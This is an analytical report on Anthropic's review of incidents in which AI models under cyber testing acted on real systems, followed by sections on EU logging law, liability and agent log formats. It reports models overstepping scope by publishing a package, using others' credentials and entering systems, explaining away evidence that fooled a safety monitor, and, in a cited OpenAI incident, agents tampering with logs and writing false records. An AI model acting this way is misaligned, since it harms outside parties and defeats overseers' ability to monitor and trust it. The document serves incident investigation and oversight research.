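In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay mainly in how people had set up the tests and less in the models' own inclinations. The argument relied heavily on the models' reasoning text. Mythos 5 and the research model had written that they were in a simulation, as the prompt had led them to expect, so it seemed arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by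 itself.

By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had added to its explanation the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It withdrew the July explanation on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and conceded that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when the only evidence was what Claude had said.

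Anthropic had the same Mythos 5 transcript in July and September, and had already quoted its most awkward passage in July. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic tested that explanation between the two reports.

### The runs that the first search missed

For the July report, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One of the runs contained the fourth incident, which happened in January, so its transcript had existed for about seven months before anyone recognised the incident.

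Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to security and logs of helper agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity.

Some basic facts also changed. In September, Anthropic wrote that the research model had entered several neighbouring systems. A day later it corrected this to say that the model had tried to enter several but had entered only one.

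### What the models wrote while they worked

At action 81, Mythos 5 ran into a barrier against automated sign-ups and wrote that it "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated. When outside security scanners later installed its package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

To find out whether the evidence justified this, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to a separate instance of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, Mythos 5's reasoning had clearly labelled only about 1% as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. (The 1% stands for three cases, so Anthropic must have classified about 270 of the run's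 nearly 1,900 actions.)

The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The separate instances had to answer the question, whereas the model in the run could ignore it. They also hadn't seen the prompt, which falsely said there was no internet access, and a reader who believed that would interpret ambiguous evidence differently. But Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, and it kept to its view even while looking for money to pay for an outside service, which would be unusual in such an exercise.

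The research model ran tests and reasoned for roughly 50,000 tokens before reaching the wrong conclusion. In its reasoning, it labelled 31% of the evidence from this period as real, while a separate instance that saw each piece alone labelled 66% as real.

Reasoning text can also omit what caused an answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. When the reasoning left it out, a complete transcript would contain the hint and a plausible argument for the answer, but would not show that the hint had changed the answer. Anthropic makes the same point about its own evidence, citing its tests of Mythos 5 and a 2026 paper by Betley and colleagues.

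Training can make the problem worse if developers reward or penalise a model for what its reasoning contains. The model may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable but hides the real grounds for its choices. Anthropic tries not to train models this way, but it disclosed in August that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs.

Misleading reasoning in a record can mislead both people and software. Anthropic reviewed the incidents with one of its monitors, a Claude model that checks transcripts for sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when the reasoning was left out, but only about 1% when it was included, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The review of the 9.2 million could have missed a persuasive transcript in the same way.

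The research model's transcript gave the opposite result. The monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results, and caught the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. Investigators therefore need both the reasoning and the actions, but they would benefit from reading the actions alone first.

### Asking the model afterwards

Anthropic also cut the transcripts off at many points, inserted a question from a person and sampled the model's answers. Around action 70, Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. Shortly afterwards, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of answers, but by action 250 this had fallen to about 15%.

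The answers also shifted when the software compacted the transcript. After the first compaction, near action 870, the rate fell almost to zero and stayed there while the model published the package. After the second, near action 1,690, it jumped to about 40%. Anthropic notes these changes but doesn't explain them. One summary may have dropped evidence that the internet was real, and the other may have dropped the model's arguments that it wasn't. To check, an investigator would have to compare each summary with the text it replaced, so the record must contain both.

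Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that operators would not read the reply (27% of answers, compared with 13% for an ordinary question). Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. That may be right, but a promise of privacy could also prompt a model to produce a confession.

When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation to enter the real company's system, it said yes in 75% of samples. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, and the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. The follow-up question strongly hints at the expected answer, so the concession is weak evidence of what the model had assumed during the attack.

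Contradictions between answers are more informative. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, the model then said that its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Anthropic points out that two contradictory answers cannot both be honest reports of what the model believed, but this doesn't establish which, if either, was honest.

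### Changing the evidence in the transcript

Replays from edited transcripts don't depend on the model's description of itself. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from action 67, just before it committed to its plan, after adding signs that the network was real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the rate at which it acted outside the exercise stayed near 45%. Adding signs that the network was simulated didn't clearly change its actions either.

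Anthropic then added one line to a tool output, saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model never continued with the original action, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

These results are consistent with part of the July explanation. Mythos 5 probably would not have published the package if it had received unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, so the lack of that evidence passes the but-for test. But the results count against the more generous part, that the model acted because it was sincerely convinced it could do no harm. A model acting on that conviction should have become more cautious once it thought the target might be real, and Mythos 5 did not.

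Opus 4.7, by contrast, responded mainly to evidence about permission. In unedited replays, it interacted with the real company's system about 69% of the time. A registration record showing that the company was years old lowered this only to 67%. A banner saying that the system did not permit access lowered it to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were harmless reading. A direct instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. The model already treated the company as real, so its mistake seems to have been about permission. A single explanation, that the models thought everything was simulated, does not fit this incident.

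The results also depend on where in the transcript the edit goes. Anthropic inserted a user message telling Mythos 5 to leave alone any system its task did not name:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action partly because its recent context is full of it. An investigator who tested only the first position would conclude that a scope limit prevents nearly all the harm. A limit in the original prompt would have come dozens of actions before the plan to publish and well over a thousand before the publication. It might have had less effect by then, or it might have kept the model from starting that course of action. The experiment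 doesn't test either possibility.

Replays also undermined the reassuring part of the July report, in which the research model recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If its decisions depend on one another, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

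Anthropic also wrote the beginning of the research model's reasoning for it. The model always stopped when this text described the environment as real and never stopped when it described the environment as simulated. But neutral text also raised the stopping rate, from 5.5% to 14%, so inserting text may itself have had some effect.

In replays of several turns, another Claude model generated the tool results, and models also graded most of the outcomes. The tested model's earlier misbehaviour stayed in its input, which may have encouraged more. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. At action 67, for example, Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time in one experiment and went ahead about 77% of the time in another, which used a different measure.

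### Readings of internal activity

As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. Anthropic used two tools to search these activations for signs of doubts that Mythos 5 didn't write down. Natural language autoencoders translate activations into paragraphs of ordinary English. The template lens (T-lens) measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

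Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and the autoencoders produced a "this is real" signal in 44 of them (19%). At one point, the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the translation described the page as real. The T-lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, slightly more than the 8.2% in a matched set.

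The autoencoders' translations sometimes contain fabricated content, and even accurate ones can be hard to interpret. In 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the translations repeatedly described it as rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that would let it continue, so the translation may only describe the text. Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive by itself but notes that it agrees with the follow-up answers.

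An investigator doesn't need to save activations during a run. Anyone with the exact inputs, the outputs and the model's weights (the numbers that define the model) can recompute the activations by processing the text again, apart from small rounding differences. But for a hosted model, normally only the provider has the weights.

Anthropic still trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since Anthropic drew the wrong conclusion from reasoning text in July. The edited replays seem to be the strongest evidence in the September report, because Anthropic changed the model's text and checked whether the model's actions changed too.

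### When the provider hides the reasoning

A company that uses a hosted model might have only part of this evidence. OpenAI released o1 in 2024 but withheld its raw reasoning and gave ChatGPT users a summary instead. When Anthropic released the Claude 4 models in 2025, its API also returned summaries of their reasoning. A company can't log text it never receives, so even a full-input record may contain only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

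Independent testers sometimes get to see a model's reasoning. METR (2026) had access "with visible reasoning" for ten business days to evaluate Mythos 5.1 before its release. A customer investigating an accident might need the same access, and would have to request it from the company whose model was suspected.

Without the reasoning text, an investigator of the Mythos 5 run could still have seen that the model published a package and used another company's credentials. But they could not have seen the model's doubts at action 81 or compared its interpretation of the evidence with those of separate instances.

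A summary could be worse than no summary if it keeps the conclusion and drops the doubts. A one-sentence summary of actions 81 and 82 might be "the model judged the environment to be simulated". That would be accurate, but it would omit that the model recognised the real internet and noted what publishing there would mean. Compaction caused a similar loss in the payment run.

### The record needed for each cause

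The models' conduct was only one of several causes, and evidence for the others lay in different places.

| Cause | Incidents | Where an investigator would find it |
|---|---|---|
| The test machines could reach the internet | All four | Network settings and connection logs |
| The prompt said that there was no internet access | All four | The exact input, compared with the network settings |
| The prompt set no limits on where to search | All four | The exact input, compared with a standard for what prompts should include |
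| The target had become unreachable | Research model, Opus 4.6 | Logs of the practice machines |
| The model had no working way to give up | Research model, Opus 4.6 | The settings of the software running the test |
| The fictional company nearly shared a name with a real one | Opus 4.7 | The exercise's design, checked against real companies |
| The model explained away evidence or pressed on regardless | All four, to different degrees | Replays and tests across many runs |

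The models' own accounts did not reveal the misconfiguration. Mythos 5 described its internet connection as an elaborate simulation, the research model described it as a sealed replica, and Opus 4.7 described it as a sign that the real company was part of the exercise. A network log would have shown connections to public addresses regardless of what the models wrote. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet before the tests could have prevented the incidents.

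It also attributed the open network to a misunderstanding between the two companies. To decide which of them should have checked the connection, someone would need their correspondence and agreements, which no agent log contains.

The exact input shows that the prompt made a false statement, but the missing scope limit is harder to find because an investigator has to know that it should have been there. In August, Anthropic gave outside testers a standard for what prompts should include. Prompts should now list what is in and out of scope, and state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. A boundary written as an instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, and it avoids a false claim that could mislead the model about where it is.

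Some of the models might have stopped if the software had allowed it. The Opus 4.6 version recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times. The research model's practice target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. When Anthropic replayed that moment with instructions explaining how to abandon the task without penalty, the model abandoned it within four turns every time. Someone who read only the model's original reasoning would see a search for a new target, and might never think to check whether the model had a way to stop.

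Another incident helps to separate the misconfiguration from the models' dispositions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The four incidents required a network left open by mistake, but Mythos 5 could behave similarly when its access was deliberate. The scope limit was apparently missing here too, since Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports AISI saying that it had not told the models to avoid the internet.

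Agents can also interfere with the record. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents tried to tamper with logs in the OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's review. Connection logs are more reliable if the agent cannot edit them.

### The search for a cause in training

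Anthropic searched the training records to explain why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did, but found no single root cause. Milder biased reasoning, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. If training had been rewarding this habit, the rate should have risen. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model correctly judged that it was in a simulation and used this to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour.

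Anthropic did identify a decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that set an impossible task and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version trained without these exercises, which scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation between runs, but which employees found much more usable.

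In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with more exercises of this kind. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. The evidence about the original decision is less clear, because the released model was also trained with new penalties for unnecessary clarifying questions, which might have made it less inclined to stop and check.

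An agent's run record, however detailed, would never contain this decision. An investigator would need the training configurations, the test scores for both versions and some account of why Anthropic chose one over the other. These records bear on whether Anthropic was careless, and Anthropic holds all of them.

### METR's independent investigation

METR's investigation could provide an outside check. By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement giving METR wide-ranging access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allowing employees to share confidential information. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published findings on the four incidents by early December 2026.

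METR's other recent work on Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on that report and did not investigate the incidents. The Decoder lists questions that METR wants incident investigations to answer, including whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and whether their planned fixes address its causes. METR would need to see much of the training evidence directly to answer them.

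Readers may not get to see that evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. A similarly redacted report on the incidents could give METR's view of what caused them without letting outsiders check it.

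## What European law and draft standards require agents to log

Anthropic could study its four incidents in detail because it had chosen to keep complete transcripts. The EU's AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk to log events automatically, but companies will still decide most of what counts as an event and how much of it to record.

### Who must keep logs, and from when

The Act gives separate duties to providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use one in their work. *Article 12* (European Commission) requires providers to build high-risk systems that "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 19* (activeMind.legal) sets a nearly identical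 duty for providers. Each party has to keep only the logs under its own control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement;
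- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The amendments leave the wording of the three logging articles unchanged, but they let the European Commission limit providers' duties for some of these products where other EU safety law protects people equally well. A system on the market before the relevant date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers often replace the model behind an agent, so an older agent's exemption may depend on whether that counts as a significant change.

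Paying invoices does not appear to be an Annex III use, so the Act would probably not require the company in the payment example to log anything. It would require logging if the company's agent screened job applicants.

The six-month minimum would be long enough for most payment errors, since an unpaid supplier is likely to complain within weeks. But Anthropic recognised its fourth incident about seven months after it happened, and by then a company that kept logs for only six months could have deleted them.

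### Would Article 12 have exposed the missing word?

If the payment agent did count as high-risk, its logs would have to cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. "Risk" here means risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so a company's lost money would not obviously qualify. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

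Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Because lawmakers explicitly required input data here, and only for matches, it is hard to argue that the rest of the article implies a duty to keep exact inputs.

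A call record seems the closest fit of the five levels, because each tool call is an event and a deployer could learn little about how the agent was operating from the final outcome alone. But the wording does not clearly require providers to log the contents of those calls. A provider could log "email read", "summary written", "request approved" and "payment sent", each with a time, and argue that this was enough. An investigator could not tell from that log that the summary had lost the word "unverified".

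On a stricter reading, a provider who knows that compaction drops warnings should record the text before and after compaction, because losing a warning is arguably the kind of situation that the log should help to identify. Published experiments on compaction strengthen this argument by making the problem easier to foresee. Even on this reading, the provider would not have to store the exact input of every model call, the record that would prove that the checking agent never received the label.

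The company that hosts the model may hold some of the missing text, such as summaries its servers produce. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. A provider could use the agreement to ask for those summaries, but the supplier could reply that Article 12 doesn't require them.

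### When evidence is missing in court

The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, may do more than the AI Act to encourage detailed records, although it contains no general duty to log. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if nobody proves they were careless, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

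Only natural persons can claim under it. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for data used for professional purposes. The company that lost 48,000 euros would have to rely on its contracts or on national negligence law.

A better example is someone who buys an assistant agent and tells it to ask before deleting anything. Compaction drops the instruction, and the agent deletes family photographs that have no backup. If the owner sues, the case could proceed like this:

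1. The owner presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. At the owner's request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court must also presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. According to the directive's recitals, a product fails such a requirement if it lacks a legally required means of logging. If the owner proves a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after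 disclosure, the owner need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

This gives manufacturers a reason to keep detailed records. If the owner approved the deletion, the transcript is the manufacturer's best defence, and without it the manufacturer may be unable to rebut the presumption.

The directive also gives manufacturers a reason not to store the transcript, since it might show that the summary left out the owner's instruction, and a court could order them to hand it over. A manufacturer that never stored the transcript has nothing to withhold. The directive does not clearly treat a failure to record as a failure to disclose, and no court has yet had to decide the point. Some manufacturers may choose to log only what the law requires.

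That would be risky in the photograph case, because deleting files without permission looks like an obvious malfunction whatever the log contains. Thin records protect a manufacturer better when the harm doesn't look like a malfunction, such as an injury from one wrong dose in an otherwise sensible medication plan. The injured person might then struggle to show that a defect was even likely.

The time limits also differ. Someone can generally sue within three years of learning about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but no later than ten years after the product went on the market. A manufacturer who deletes logs after six months could face a claim long after its best evidence is gone.

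### Three formats for an agent's log

Technical standards may fill in some of what Article 12 leaves open. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The relevant drafts are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that refers to it. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. CEN-CENELEC expects to publish the European standard on 30 May 2027 (*prEN 18229-1*, 2026). In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers a non-binding guide to record-keeping.

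The 2025 text of ISO/IEC 24970, in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has developers choose which events to log according to risk. They must log inputs and outputs "relevant to event detection" as often as is feasible and necessary to manage the risk. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists mainly error codes, severity, retries and escalations as required contents of the entries, along with times and component identifiers. The draft also lists user requests and their outcomes among the triggers for logging, so a log that followed it would probably show the payment. But the log might not show that a summary omitted one word, because the omission raises no error and the developer might not have chosen compaction as an event to log.

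According to the draft's introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", but the draft requires them to explain and justify their criteria for choosing which events to log. An investigator could therefore find out whether the payment agent's developer had considered logging summaries and why they decided against it. That would be useful evidence of whether the developer had been careless, even though the summary itself was gone.

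OpenTelemetry, the general monitoring standard that Zhu and Pu used in their tests, has conventions for generative AI that define fields for the model, the operation, token counts, messages and tool calls. These conventions still had "development" status in the versions published in late 2025. Recording full messages, system instructions, tool arguments and tool results was optional, and software was not supposed to do it by default. A developer who turns it on gets something close to a full-input record. Developers can also store the text elsewhere and put a reference to it in the log.

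Even the default fields can sometimes help. If the fraudulent email was 2,000 tokens long and the checking agent's input was only 600, the checking agent cannot have received the whole email. The investigator still wouldn't know whether those 600 tokens included the word "unverified".

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format designed for agents. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, which expires on 19 February 2027. Each entry must record the agent, its version, the session, the type of action, the outcome, and whether the software wrote the entry before or after the action. For a high-risk system, the software must write an entry before any action that moves money.

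The format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and uses hashes instead, which are short fingerprints calculated from the text. It requires hashes of tool arguments and results, but a hash of the agent's input is optional. Developers who want the raw text must keep it in a separate system with its own access controls, linked to the log by an identifier.

Sharif's example is a payment agent that transfers 500 pounds. Its log has six entries, which record the start of the session, a sanctions check, the result, an approval with a confidence of 0.97, the payment and the end of the session. None includes the payee's account number, so if the invented company had used this format alone, its log of the fraudulent payment could have looked like the log of a legitimate one, apart from the hashes. The format also has no action type for compaction, so the log might not show the step that lost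 the word.

| Format | Status | What it records | Exact inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft in June 2026 | Events chosen according to risk, including errors and user requests | Mandatory only if relevant to detecting a chosen event (2025 text) |
| OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI | In development in late 2025 | Models, operations, times and token counts, with messages and tool contents as options | Optional, and off by default |
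| Agent Audit Trail | Individual draft of August 2026 | Actions, outcomes and hashes of tool arguments and results | Forbidden in the log; a hash is optional |

The Agent Audit Trail's legal references need checking. Sharif gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duties, which the EU had postponed the month before, and describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life cycle processes.

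### What a hash chain proves

Sharif also uses hashes to reveal changes to the log. The hash function, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

previous hash in entry N = SHA-256(entry N − 1)

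Suppose entry 3 contains the hash of the summary, and entry 4 records the approval and the hash of entry 3. After the loss, someone at the company replaces the stored summary with one that includes "unverified" and updates entry 3 to match. This changes the hash of entry 3, so anyone who recalculates it can see that it no longer matches the one stored in entry 4.

The person could hide this by recalculating entry 4 and every entry after it. The chain therefore offers little protection if one party controls the whole log. Sharif recommends storing a hash of the session in a separate system that accepts new data but does not allow changes, preferably one run by a different operator. If an auditor holds that hash, the company cannot rewrite the earlier entries unnoticed. Signatures also help if the person trying to change the log does not have the signing key.

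The chain has to allow for deletion, because people can sometimes require a company to erase their personal data. Sharif's solution replaces the entry with a marker that keeps the original hash, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. An investigator can see that somebody deleted an entry, but cannot tell from the chain whether the stated reason was genuine.

A hash chain also does not prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the payment agent logs "account confirmed with supplier" without contacting anyone, the chain preserves that false statement. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators found that some agent records were false (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

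The chain also does not reveal an action that nobody logged. Sharif therefore recommends that, above the lowest levels of trust, a component independent of the agent should write the log, such as a gateway that all the agent's tool calls pass through. The gateway's log would show that the agent never called or emailed the supplier through its tools. It would also include the fraudster's email, but an investigator would still have to find out whether the bank details in it were genuine.

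### What investigators should receive

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from three kinds of cause that an investigator needs to distinguish: system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. In the payment run, the compaction prompt would be a system factor and the fraudulent email a contextual one. If the checking agent had received the label and misread it, the misreading would be a cognitive factor.

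To tell these apart, they want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. The logs would include sensitive material such as user prompts and the model's reasoning, which public incident reports usually leave out. This goes well beyond the wording of Article 12 and comes closer to a full-input record. Access to the system could also allow some replays.

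Ezell and colleagues separate what an incident report should contain from what developers and deployers should keep and give to investigators on request. This seems sensible because an investigator may need the whole email thread behind a payment, while the public does not. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, goes further and wants a law requiring companies to publish traces of what their engineers asked and what their agents did.

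OpenAI gave outside investigators much of this voluntarily. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, although OpenAI's report left out the prompt. European law might not have required OpenAI to report the incident. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a model goes on the market, and an internal research model carried out most of the attack.

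### The privacy case against full inputs

The exact inputs of an office agent contain other people's emails, names and bank details, often repeated across model calls. Many of these people never chose to use the agent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union confirms that data protection law still applies to personal data processed under the AI Act.

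Article 12's vagueness makes it harder for a company to justify logging full inputs. A legal duty to keep logs justifies keeping only the data that the duty covers. If the Act doesn't require full inputs, the company needs another reason to keep them, such as its interest in investigating fraud.

One reply is to redact the inputs by replacing each account number with a consistent code, such as "Account 17", wherever it appears. This would be better than blanking out the numbers, which would remove the evidence that an investigator of the payment needs most. The investigator could follow the account from the email to the summary and the payment, and see where "unverified" disappeared, without learning the number. But automatic redaction can miss personal details or remove a word that later matters, and replaying a redacted input may not reproduce what the agent did.

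An attacker can often recover a short value from its hash by guessing the value and checking whether the hash matches, even though, as Sharif writes, nobody can reverse the hash itself. A German account number has at most ten digits after the bank code, so someone who knew the bank and the rest of the payment request could try all 10 billion possibilities on a modern graphics card in under a minute. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

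A company can also keep the full text but restrict who can open it, for example by requiring two people to approve each request and logging every access. This preserves the evidence, but someone may still steal it. The Next Web reported that during the Hugging Face incident, agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for a monitoring tool. A large archive of full inputs would be an attractive target for the same kind of attack.

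Deleting records early limits how much a thief could take, but it also destroys evidence of harm discovered late. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, describes the six-month minimum as a baseline for companies' retention schedules. That minimum applies to the logs that a high-risk system generates, so a company that stores exact inputs separately might be able to delete those inputs sooner.

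For the payment agent, the company could combine these measures by keeping full inputs under restricted access until suppliers have had time to notice a missing payment, and keeping a redacted call record for longer. When someone complains, it should stop deleting anything from that run. The GDPR allows companies to refuse erasure of data they need for legal claims, but this exception doesn't help if the company deleted the input before anyone knew there was a claim.

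## One payment error recorded at five levels: cost and answerable questions

Before a company decides which of the payment agent's records to redact or delete, it needs to know what an investigator could learn from each kind. The invented extracts below show the same payment recorded at each of the five levels. The supplier's real account ends in 4417 and the fraudster's ends in 9352.

### The same payment, five times

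A run record fits in four lines:

```
agent: invoice-payer      run: 7f3a
task: pay the invoices due on 12 May
started: 09:02            finished: 09:47
outcome: 48,000 EUR sent to account ending 9352
```

This record shows which agent paid, as long as each agent has its own identity. If several agents share one company login, even that may be unclear. Nothing in the record looks wrong, so the company would probably hear about the problem from the supplier.

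The call record adds the steps:

```
1  register lookup, supplier 208   account ending 4417
2  open email 5531                 "new account ending 9352"  [unverified]
3  model output: summary           "Supplier 208: 48,000 EUR, account ending 9352"
4  model output: payment request   48,000 EUR to account ending 9352
5  model output: checking agent    "Approved"
6  payment tool                    48,000 EUR sent
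```

The word "unverified" disappears between entries 2 and 3. An investigator can see this only because the software logged the summary. If the developer had logged only tool calls and payment requests, entry 3 would be missing, and the payment agent would appear to have read the warning and ignored it.

The full-input record shows everything the checking agent received:

```
step 5    model: checker-2    temperature: 0.7    tools: none
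instructions: "Check the request for errors or signs of fraud."
request: "Supplier 208: pay 48,000 EUR to account ending 9352"
other text: none
```

The last line shows that the checking agent never received the email or its label. The first line shows that the agent had no tool for looking up the supplier's usual account, so it could not have found the discrepancy by itself.

The value record traces the account number back from the payment:

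```
account in step 6:  copied by software from step 4
account in step 4:  same digits as in step 3
account in step 3:  same digits as in email 5531; not in register entry
```

The software recorded the first of these links as it copied the number, whereas somebody inferred the other two by comparing digits.

The replayable record says where a rerun can start and what it needs:

```
restart point: after step 3
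conversation and memory notes: saved copy 91c2
mailbox and register: saved copies from 09:31
payment tool: has lasting effects, replace with a fake
```

The last question is whether restoring the word would have stopped the payment. This record doesn't contain the answer, so the investigator has to rerun the agents, and even many reruns give only a range of probabilities for this particular payment.

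| Question | Run record | Call record | Full-input record | Value record | Replayable record | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| When did "unverified" disappear? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| What did the checking agent see? | No | Only a guess | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Where did the account number come from? | No | Probably the email | Probably the email | The email | The email | 4, or 2 if matching the digits is enough |
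| Would restoring the word have stopped the payment? | No | No | No | No | As a probability, after reruns | 5 |

The table describes one simple run, and the lowest levels could differ in other runs. There is little systematic evidence to check it against, since Wang and colleagues found that none of the benchmarks catalogued in their survey tests the complete chain of provenance.

### How much space a longer run takes

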